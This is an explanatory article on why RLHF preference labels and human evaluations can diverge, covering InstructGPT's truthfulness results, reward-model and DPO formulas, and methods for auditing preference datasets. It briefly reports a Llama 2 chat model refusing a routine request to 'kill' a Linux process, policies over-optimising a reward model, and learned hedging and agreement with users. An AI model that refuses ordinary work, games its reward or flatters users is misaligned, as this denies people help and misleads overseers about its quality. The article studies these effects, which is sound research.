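# When preference data and human evaluation measure different things: factuality, creativity and other untrained qualities in RLHF experiments

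## How preference training and human evaluation can come apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model using people's judgements of its output. Raters compare two or more responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones. Developers use the method for qualities that no one can express as a formula, such as whether an answer is helpful or pleasant to read. People often evaluate the tuned model too, but they may judge it on other qualities, such as whether its claims are true or its stories are original. The method doesn't guarantee that the preferences collected for training contained information about those qualities.

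InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its GPT-3 language model, is an early case in which training and evaluation had different priorities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The researchers knowingly accepted this mismatch because training a model to put truth or safety ahead of a user's request means teaching it to refuse some requests. They left the design of refusals to later work.

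The reversal had an exception. The evaluation guide let raters choose a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice.

### What the InstructGPT evaluation found

Overall, labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

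OpenAI used two tests related to truth. TruthfulQA measures truthfulness in a narrow sense, using 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The other test measured faithfulness by counting how often the model made something up in "closed-domain" tasks such as summarisation, where a response should contain only information from the supplied text. Neither test covers factuality in general, meaning whether the claims in a response are true of the world.

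Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as untuned GPT-3, and that it invented information in 21% of closed-domain responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), also compares InstructGPT with the intermediate model, GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example responses but before any preference training. That comparison is less favorable to InstructGPT. The announcement's figures combine all model sizes.

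| Model | TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | Hallucination rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.224 | 0.414 |
| SFT | 0.206 | 0.078 |
| InstructGPT | 0.413 | 0.172 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed most hallucinations, but some returned in InstructGPT. InstructGPT's hallucination rate was more than double the SFT model's, while its TruthfulQA score also doubled. It therefore did worse on one measure and better on the other, though both could be mistaken for measures of truthfulness in general.

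The helpfulness-first labels may well be the cause, but OpenAI did not repeat the training with truthfulness-first labels, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of everything else that changed. For example, the SFT model may have written shorter responses, which gave it fewer chances to make things up. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the resulting model.

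The size of the TruthfulQA gain also depended on the prompt. In automatic scoring of the largest models with a plain question-and-answer prompt, 25% of GPT-3's answers and 69% of InstructGPT's were both truthful and informative. When the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was completely certain, the shares were 24% and 32%. InstructGPT tended to give that reply, which counts as truthful but not informative.

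*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), a later study, reports that accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA dropped by 25% on average across several other models and two preference-training algorithms. It attributes most of the drop to supervised fine-tuning. This does not refute the InstructGPT result, because picking one of four or five options is a different task from writing an answer. But before applying a finding that RLHF improves or reduces truthfulness to another experiment, researchers should check which training stage produced the change and how truthfulness was tested.

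### From example responses to a tuned model

The pipeline behind InstructGPT has three steps, and most of its successors keep some version of them.

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses, for about 13,000 prompts in OpenAI's case, and the model learned to imitate them. Preference training starts from this fine-tuned model and usually also uses a fixed copy of it as the reference model, which the tuned model must stay close to.

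The developer next collects preference data. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a pair for every two responses, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. The developer uses these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

The link between the number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the field, presents as the standard basis for reward models. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward score:

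$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, which the function $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising this loss:

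$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

The reward model's loss is the average, over all labelled pairs, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The loss is largest when the model is confident and wrong. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, a score of 4 means nothing on its own. OpenAI therefore had to set the zero point by hand, and chose it so that the contractors' example responses scored zero on average.

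In the last step the developer tunes the language model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy, written $\pi$. The aim is a high reward without too much change:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\text{average reward of } \pi \;-\; \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

This objective is maximized by the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the probabilities of responses have shifted, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model and reduces the influence of the reward.

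Early work usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this step. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small, limited steps so that well-scored responses become more likely. No human looks at these responses. OpenAI ran this loop on about 31,000 prompts with $\beta$ at 0.02. It also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because without it the models' scores fell on several standard language tests.

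Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. For any given reward, the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy. A response's reward equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry compares two responses to the same prompt, so that last term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy alone:

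$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Relative to the reference model, the policy should increase the probability of the chosen response more than that of the rejected one. The labels serve the same purpose as before, but the developer trains one network, while PPO needs several.

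Training recipes have become more complex since 2022. Lambert describes current models as the product of many rounds of training, which include both preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for instance, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. Developers still depend on raters' choices for qualities such as a story's originality, which a program cannot check.

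### What one overall label compresses

A rater comparing two responses may notice many things about them, but the training loss uses only which one the rater preferred. InstructGPT's labellers also scored each response's quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, but the loss doesn't use those answers or scores. OpenAI encouraged labellers to mark responses of similar quality as ties, then dropped the ties before training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert notes that early projects with an eight-point preference scale also reduced it to a binary signal.

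The chapter also notes that "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown. This matters for factuality because both responses may be wrong, and the less wrong one is still recorded as chosen.

A preference label combines separate qualities into one judgment. Suppose response A is one unit more helpful than response B because it is clearer and more complete, but one unit less truthful because it contains a false date. A rater who gives helpfulness twice the weight of truthfulness scores A one point higher (2 − 1) and, under the Bradley–Terry model, picks it about 73% of the time. A second rater with the opposite weights scores A one point lower and picks it about 27% of the time. Both raters are careful and consistent. A reward model trained on the first rater's choices would predict those choices well, but it would be wrong about the second rater's choices more often than not. The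 developer also couldn't tell from the label "A beat B" that A's date was false.

With enough varied pairs, a reward model can recover part of what individual labels don't show, since some pairs differ mainly in truthfulness and others mainly in clarity. Before training, a developer can check whether a dataset contains such pairs and whether raters' choices followed those differences. However, the reward model learns to weight these qualities as the raters did.

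Preference training may also teach a model habits that nobody asked for. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including a preference for longer responses and for agreement with the user's stated beliefs. Ouyang and colleagues suspected a related effect in their own models. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and they thought the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

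### How the human evaluation differed

In the InstructGPT project, human evaluation differed from preference data collection in several ways. The two are easy to confuse because both consist of choices that raters make under instructions.

| | Training labels | Final human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test | The same pool, plus a separate group who had not taken the test |
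| First priority | Helpfulness | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
| Prompts | Written by labellers or sent in by customers | From customers absent from the training data, including prompts meant for GPT-3 |
| Record | Rankings, turned into pairs | Preference against a fixed SFT model, a 1–7 score, and yes-or-no judgements such as "hallucination" |

Changing the raters seems to have mattered least. The separate group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labellers did. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of some groups of labellers, accuracy fell only from 72.4% at predicting those groups' preferences to 69.6% at predicting another group's. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, about 73%. Still, all the raters came through the same two vendors, and people from a different background might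 have disagreed more.

The mix of training prompts is a more likely source of the mismatch. The researchers measured hallucination only on tasks like summarisation and closed question answering. Those two made up under 7% of the prompts in the reward model's data, so it had seen few comparisons on them, while open-ended generation made up 46%. Invention is often acceptable in a story, and raters can be right to reward it there. Questions with false premises were even rarer in the data. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, which the researchers attributed to the small number of such questions in training.

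The criteria also differ in form. Raters answer a yes-or-no question about hallucination for every response, however good the rest of it is. In an overall comparison, they can notice a hallucination and still prefer the response because its explanation is clear and friendly.

### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the general problem objective mismatch. The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to predict its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. The most accurate predictor does not always lead to the best performance. They argue that developers using RLHF make the unproven assumption that a rising reward score means better results on the final evaluation. They trace the problem to three links between parts of the process that are not numerically tied to one another.

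The policy may find responses that the reward model scores highly for reasons the raters would reject, which is known as over-optimisation. Lambert and Calandra add that developers often spend extra computing power looking for stable runs with steadily rising reward, and so select runs by a score they should doubt. InstructGPT offers some evidence of over-optimisation. Human ratings were poor at $\beta = 0$, where no penalty kept the policy near the reference model as it was trained to increase reward. They were also poor at $\beta = 2$, where the penalty left little room for improvement.

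Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with held-out preference labels, and the highest accuracy is usually between 60% and 75%. This test cannot detect whether the labels and the human evaluation measure different qualities, because the held-out labels come from the same raters, following the same instructions, as the training labels. A reward model that matched every InstructGPT training label would still have prioritized helpfulness, even though the human evaluation prioritized truthfulness.

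According to Lambert and Calandra, the link between policy and evaluation contributes least to the problem but is where the problem is easiest to see. A developer can plot an evaluation score against reward during training and see whether the two diverge.

The paper is a position paper and measures none of these correlations. Its examples are failures that users noticed, such as a Llama 2 chat model refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which is a routine task. There is also evidence against its argument. Ouyang and colleagues chose among their SFT models by reward score because they had found that it predicted human preference better than loss on held-out data did, so the correlation with overall preference was strong enough to be useful. The argument is stronger for single qualities such as faithfulness, which the reward score was never meant to measure and which optimisation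 can change even when the preference labels hardly cover them.

DPO removes the separate reward model. Lambert and Calandra think this eases the mismatch between reward and policy by training both as one, but makes the parts harder to study separately. They also think it leaves the problems of selecting preference data and of evaluation unchanged. This seems right, because the DPO loss contains the same chosen and rejected responses as the reward-model loss. If the raters put helpfulness first, DPO will also train mainly for helpfulness.

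### Did the method work, and is the model good for its use?

Researchers can evaluate a tuned model to answer either of these questions, and a lot of confusion comes from treating the answer to one as the answer to the other.

A preference-training method works if it moves the policy towards what the labels rewarded. A fair test compares the tuned model with the reference model on the same kind of prompts used in training, with raters following the same instructions as the original labellers. If those instructions put helpfulness first and raters prefer the tuned model's new responses, the method worked. A fall in factuality would count against it only if the labels had favoured factual responses.

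Whether a model is good for its intended use depends on what its users need, not on what the preference labels contain. Pretraining on text alone can produce a model that meets those needs, and a model can still fail to meet them after preference training has gone as planned.

InstructGPT's preference data put helpfulness first, while its final evaluation mostly put truthfulness first, in line with what OpenAI cared about in the end. Even so, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model of the same size 73% of the time. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes would have had reason to care more about hallucinations and pick the SFT model, whose hallucination rate was 7.8%, compared with 17.2% for InstructGPT.

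## Checking which qualities the preference data can teach

OpenAI knew that InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first because it had written their instructions. A team that downloads a public preference dataset usually doesn't know what the raters rewarded, but it can find out a lot before training.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed ones. A dataset contains a *measurable preference* on a dimension, such as factuality or length, if the paired responses differ on it. It contains an *expressed preference* if that difference predicts which response the raters chose. Suppose a developer wants to learn whether people prefer advice based on secular or traditional values. If both responses in every pair reflect the same values, the labels can't show this, however many raters there are. The data cover a dimension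 only if it is measurable and the raters favored the direction the developer wants.

### A reward with two weights

A small example shows how coverage can fail. Suppose a reward model scores responses on only two dimensions:

$$r = w_s \cdot \text{style} + w_f \cdot \text{factuality}$$

If responses A and B differ by $\Delta_s$ in style and by $\Delta_f$ in factuality, the Bradley–Terry model gives

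$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_s\,\Delta_s + w_f\,\Delta_f\big)$$

If both responses in every pair are equally factual, $\Delta_f$ is always zero and $w_f$ drops out of the formula. Weights of 0, 5 and −5 all fit the data equally well. Training will still give $w_f$ a value, but that value will come from the starting point and any penalty on large weights, not from the raters' choices.

A different problem arises when the better-written response in every pair is also the more factual one, and the gap is the same size for both qualities. Then $\Delta_s = \Delta_f$, and the data determine only the sum $w_s + w_f$. The weights in each row below sum to 2, so every row fits such a dataset equally well.

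| $w_s$ | $w_f$ | Predicted wins for a response one unit better on both | Predicted wins for a stylish, false response over a plain, true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

Held-out pairs from the same dataset can't distinguish these reward models, because they contain no pair like the one in the last column. The difference matters once the policy starts writing polished responses with false claims. Real datasets are seldom this extreme, but a strong correlation causes much of the same problem. In ordinary regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two differences makes the variance of each estimated weight about ten times larger than with no correlation, and the effect in logistic regression is roughly the same.

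Raters can also miss differences that the pairs contain. Suppose two responses match in style but one has a factual error, and raters who notice the error pick the accurate response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a $w_f$ of 2.2. If only one rater in ten notices and the others pick at random, the accurate response wins 54% of the time and the fitted $w_f$ is 0.16. The reward model then predicts the raters' choices as well as any model could, but it will score a response with a factual error above an accurate one if its style is slightly better.

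Collecting more labels of the same kind solves none of these problems. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" to mean all the rewards that remain equally plausible when feedback is uninformative, and they propose choosing whatever does best under the worst reward in that set. The table's rows all belong to one such set. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) takes a causal inference approach and lists positivity among its assumptions. In causal inference generally, positivity means that every combination a researcher wants to compare must have some chance of appearing in the data. In the two-weight example, the dataset needs some pairs in which one response has better style and the other is more factual.

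### Auditing a dataset without a list of qualities

Nobody can write down in advance every dimension on which two responses might differ, so Movva and colleagues built a method that finds the dimensions in the data. They begin by splitting the probability of a labelled pair into three factors. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the responses and $l$ for the label, it is

$$\Pr(x)\cdot\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot\Pr(l \mid x, y_A, y_B)$$

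The first two factors, for the prompts and the responses, determine what can be measured, so a developer can audit them before paying for any labels.

The method converts each response to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracts B's embedding from A's. The resulting numbers describe how the responses differ, but people can't interpret them. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active features, then learns to express each difference with about four of 32 features. A feature's value is positive when A has more of it and negative when B does. Movva and colleagues train a new autoencoder for each dataset. They leave the prompt out of the embedding because including it improved label predictions only a little on average.

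To name each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs with very high values and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". It repeats this with different pairs to give five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then judges 300 other pairs against each description, and Movva and colleagues keep the description for which these judgments correlate best with the feature's values. They call this correlation "fidelity" and discard features for which it is not statistically significant. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain, so the final list omits much of what the autoencoder found. By my calculation, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass the significance test.

 

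The last step uses the labels. For each feature $z_j$, a logistic regression estimates how well it predicts the raters' choice when the responses are the same length:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(c + b_j z_j + g\,\Delta_{\text{words}}\big)$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\Delta_{\text{words}}$ is the difference in word count and $g$ is its weight. The coefficient $b_j$ measures the expressed preference. Increasing the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of A winning by $e^{b_j}$. Controlling for length is optional, but without it, features that mostly track length look preferred for reasons other than length. The regression does not control for the other features, so if polished responses also tend to be the accurate ones, both qualities will look preferred, as in the two-weight example. Movva and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a feature caused the raters' choices,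 but that a model can learn it either way.

### What the responses let raters choose between

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two chatbots), Community Alignment, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, PRISM, a collection of Reddit comments, PKU-SafeRLHF and the mixture used to train the Tulu 3 models.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the preferences that can be measured from the two datasets differ. In PRISM, responses to questions about topics such as abortion or religion differ mainly in whether the model engages at all, along with style and tone. Responses in Community Alignment are fairly constant in style but vary in content. For example, one response recommends practical steps and another a change of mindset, or one is optimistic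 and another critical.

The likely reason is how each project produced its responses. PRISM sampled them independently from 21 language models at a high temperature, which makes output more random. Community Alignment asked a single model for four responses with "diverse values". The projects differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the result is what one would expect from the sampling methods. Random sampling gives raters whatever variation the models happen to produce. A developer who wants labels about originality or accuracy may have to ask for responses that vary in that quality.

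A single number for how much two responses differ is a poor substitute for knowing which qualities they differ in. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured the similarity of paired responses' embeddings and found many more very similar pairs in HH-RLHF than in UltraFeedback, a dataset with machine-generated ratings. For reward models with a billion parameters or more, training only on the less similar pairs worked about as well as training on a random sample of the same size.

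### What the raters chose

Movva and colleagues tested how much of the raters' behaviour the features capture by predicting the labels from the features alone and comparing the result with a fine-tuned reward model. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered 93% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so an audit of HH-RLHF using these features leaves out most of what a reward model can learn from it.

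Some evidence also suggests that the features match the raters' own reasons. Some Community Alignment annotators explained why they preferred a response, and the method never used these explanations. A language model judged that 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the response pair's four active features, compared with 33% when four features were chosen at random from the inactive ones.

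Raters in most datasets liked direct answers and structured formatting, but many other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. To compare datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge 10,000 pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature compared. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred responses that turned down violent or illegal requests, but on LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues later relabelled some of the LMArena pairs to correct this. Developers often mix several datasets for training, and such preferences may then cancel out or combine in unintended ways.

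Two of the findings are relevant to factuality, although neither measures it. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question lost 14 points, and on Reddit, definitive answers gained 8. A model that learns not to admit ignorance has to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

An expressed preference can also be misleading. Community Alignment's annotators marked down responses that emphasised environmental sustainability by 34 points, even though 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model might also apply the penalty to prompts where sustainability is relevant.

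Averages over a whole dataset make this kind of mistake hard to see. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes an audit that groups similar pairs and looks for the groups in which a feature is most strongly associated with the chosen or the rejected response. It compares each group with the rest of the data instead of with zero, since a feature may be associated with chosen responses everywhere just because they are longer. A developer could use the same approach to check whether raters penalised factual errors in answers to medical questions, for example, even if they ignored them in casual conversation.

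### Why a clean audit does not certify factuality

*What's in My Human Feedback?* cannot show that a dataset covers factuality. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because correctness might dominate the labels and partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. Two biographies that differ only in a birth date would have almost the same embedding, so the autoencoder would have very little information to tell them apart. Responses may therefore differ in factuality even if the audit lists no feature for it. Raters' preference for "a direct, concrete answer with specific details" is not evidence of factuality either, because the details may be false.

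Creative writing is also hard to check, because the features may exist without anyone being able to name them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports an attempt to describe features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a model's activations on 7,008 stories. The descriptions sounded plausible, for example "alien-POV human-exceptionalism reveal". But when a judge scored the stories using the descriptions of the twelve strongest features, the scores barely correlated with eleven of the features themselves (between 0 and 0.11), and the correlation for the twelfth was 0.24. Anyone who audits a dataset of stories should check each description against fresh examples before concluding that raters rewarded originality.

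### Starting from a fixed list

An audit that begins with a list of qualities can include factual errors by name, as long as someone or something can detect them.

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 5,200 Chatbot Arena conversations using 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo rated both responses in each conversation on properties such as friendliness and clarity, then counted minor, moderate and severe errors using a reference answer it had generated. The errors included false facts, contradictions, and mistakes in mathematics and code. The study excluded responses that GPT-4-Turbo marked as impossible for it to check reliably. Four of the researchers reviewed a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had detected.

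They then fitted all the properties together, so each result estimates the effect of one property with the others held equal. If one response did better only on the stated kind of error, its estimated chance of winning was:

| Judge | Fewer minor errors | Fewer moderate errors | Fewer severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 49% | 52% | 63% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 58% | 76% |

The human voters were almost indifferent to minor and moderate errors. The statistical model assumes that most effects are small, which pulls weak ones towards 50%, so the true effect of moderate errors may be somewhat larger. GPT-4-Turbo also counted the errors itself, which could help explain why it appears more sensitive to them than people do. Still, a developer who trained on these votes could expect a fairly weak signal against less than severe errors. The voters also disliked responses that admitted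 their limits.

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, present a method called PROFILE with a list of 13 factors. They include hallucination, which PROFILE defines as the share of claims that are incorrect compared with a source text, and misinformation, the share that may be incorrect or misleading. GPT-4o splits responses into individual claims to measure both. Each factor's score is

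$$\frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, $D$ counts those in which it has less, and $T$ counts ties. In human-labelled summaries of Reddit posts, the strongest factors were whether the summary kept the original's intent (0.60) and its level of formality (0.59). On WebGPT, a dataset of answers based on web documents, raters preferred answers without hallucinations. WebGPT's raters compared answers for factual accuracy as well as usefulness, so this is some evidence that labels can carry a preference for accuracy when the task asks for it.

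The score depends on how ties are treated. Suppose a factor differs in 40 of 100 pairs, and the preferred response has more of it in 30 of them. The score is 0.5 if the 60 tied pairs are left out and 0.2 if they count. PROFILE leaves them out when it analyses judgements of existing responses, which makes the raters' preference clearer but hides how few pairs differ in that factor. An audit should report both scores. PROFILE also scores each factor separately, so a preference for length can look like a preference for more facts.

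*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) has a language model propose principles that might explain the labels, rather than starting from a preset list. It then looks for a short set of principles that lets a model reconstruct the labels. Movva and colleagues compared the ten leading features from each method on five datasets. In total, 43 of the 50 features from their own method significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. When they put both sets into one regression, though, it did better on PKU-SafeRLHF. Its principles were broader, and the two methods seem to complement each other.

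| Audit | Source of the qualities | Factual errors | Measurable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Differences between embeddings | Unlikely to detect them | Yes, before labelling |
| Findeis et al. | Principles that a language model proposes | Only if a principle mentions them | No |
| Li and colleagues | List of 29 properties | Yes, by severity | Only for the listed properties |
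| Oh and colleagues | List of 13 factors | Yes, as shares of claims | Only for the listed factors |

For factuality, a team will probably need to check the claims in a sample of pairs itself, and the sample may have to be large. Suppose it checks 500 pairs and finds 60 in which one response is more accurate, and the raters chose that response in 33 of them, or 55%. The margin of error is about 13 points, so the raters may have ignored errors or cared about them a good deal. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 55% from 50% would take nearly 800 pairs that differ in accuracy. If 12% of pairs differ, as in this sample, the team would have to check about 6,500.

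### Not caring and not noticing

If raters chose the more accurate response only half the time, even a very large sample would not show why. They may not have valued accuracy, or they may not have noticed the error.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, shows that comparisons alone cannot settle this. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a rater choosing A over B are

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = d + a\,\Delta$$

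$\Delta$ is how much better A would seem to a rater who took in everything relevant and applied the developer's intended standard. The multiplier $a$ is the attention the rater gives to that difference, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of favouring the first response or a familiar format. A gap of 0.2 with an attention of 1 gives a 55% vote for A, as does a gap of 4 with an attention of 0.05. Xing calls the first kind of comparison hard because close and the second hard because hidden. Standard reward modelling treats both as small gaps.

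To prove this, we can choose any rewards and levels of attention, subtract $a\Delta$ from each pair's observed log-odds, and use the remainder as that pair's default. The model then reproduces the votes exactly. Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any rewards that agree with the majority on every compared pair will still fit if attention can vary from pair to pair. A larger reward model or more votes would not remove the ambiguity. But if a developer had good reason to think that attention was the same for all pairs, and there were no defaults, the standard method would recover the rewards up to a scale factor.

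Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, perhaps because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority is right in every comparison, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes for each pair ranks B above A, because no set of scores can match all three results and B's large win over C raises B's score.

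When attention $a$ is weak, the number of labels needed to find out which response is better grows as $1/a^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many labels. If attention is zero, no number of labels is enough to tell which response is better.

Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 32 models. A single score per model can't account for results that form a cycle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or for milder inconsistencies like the one above. Such patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The excess is small, and Xing acknowledges that it doesn't show that attention is the cause, since pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern.

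The near-zero preference against minor errors in Li and colleagues' analysis could therefore arise because raters did not mind the errors or because they did not notice them. A developer can test this by giving some raters more time or a list of checked facts and seeing whether their choices change.

### How stable the labels are

The same rater may also give different answers to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect genuine preferences, looked for cases where one person had rated the same or similar content more than once in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. On the datasets' scales of 0 to 100, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the repeated cases in PRISM and 36% of the similar cases in PluriHarms. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

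In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so the inconsistencies did not average out. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these annotators produces better reward models. The figures come from ratings of single items, so they don't give an error rate for choices between two responses, which people may find easier.

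Separate evidence suggests that preference labels can be unstable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models trained on unstable labels showed no visible change on standard metrics.

Experiments by Shen and colleagues help explain why the metrics miss label noise. They randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets, and their reward models still reached between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random reversals mostly make a reward model less confident without changing which response it ranks higher. A response that would win 90% of the time with clean labels still wins 66% of the time after 30% of them are reversed. Weak preferences suffer more in practice. A 55% preference shrinks to 52%, and an audit would need about six times as many pairs to detect it. Accuracy on held-out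 labels can't reveal this noise, so a team that collects its own data should show raters some pairs twice, with the order of the responses reversed.

### From differences in the pairs to differences in the model

An audit is useful only if models learn the differences it finds. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) tested this by comparing how chosen responses differ from rejected ones with how a model's responses changed after DPO.

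They listed 11 relevant features, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and 21 irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm and writing style. GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs. It then did the same for 200 pairs in which the tuned and original models had answered the same new prompt. In a case study of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the two distributions were similar for both relevant and irrelevant features, so differences that were common in the training pairs were also common between the tuned model and the original.

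In another dataset, Huang and Goyal labeled responses by their source instead of their quality. For every prompt, they marked the response from Gemma-2-9B, the stronger model, as chosen and the one from Mistral-7B as rejected. Only 36% of the differences in these pairs were improvements in a relevant feature, compared with 42% when LLaMA-2 had written both responses and a reward model had picked the better one. After training, the shares were 19% and 30%. Gemma's responses also contained more emojis, and the tuned models' responses reflected such differences in style.

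The evidence supports a looser relationship between what the pairs contain and what models learn than the proportional one Huang and Goyal describe. Of their five LLaMA-2 datasets, the one whose pairs had the second-highest share of improvements came fourth after training. GPT-4o-mini may also tend to name the same few features whatever it reads, which would make any two distributions look alike. The labels came from a reward model or a fixed rule, so human labels could give different results. If the relationship also holds for human labels, a difference that appears in most pairs, such as formatting, should show up in the tuned model far more than one that appears in a few, such as a corrected date.

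## Predicting what training does to qualities the data left out

Preference training can change a quality that no rater thought about. If raters prefer confident answers, the model learns to sound confident, and its answers may be correct more or less often as a result. Which happens depends on the responses the model already writes, so a developer can forecast it before training starts.

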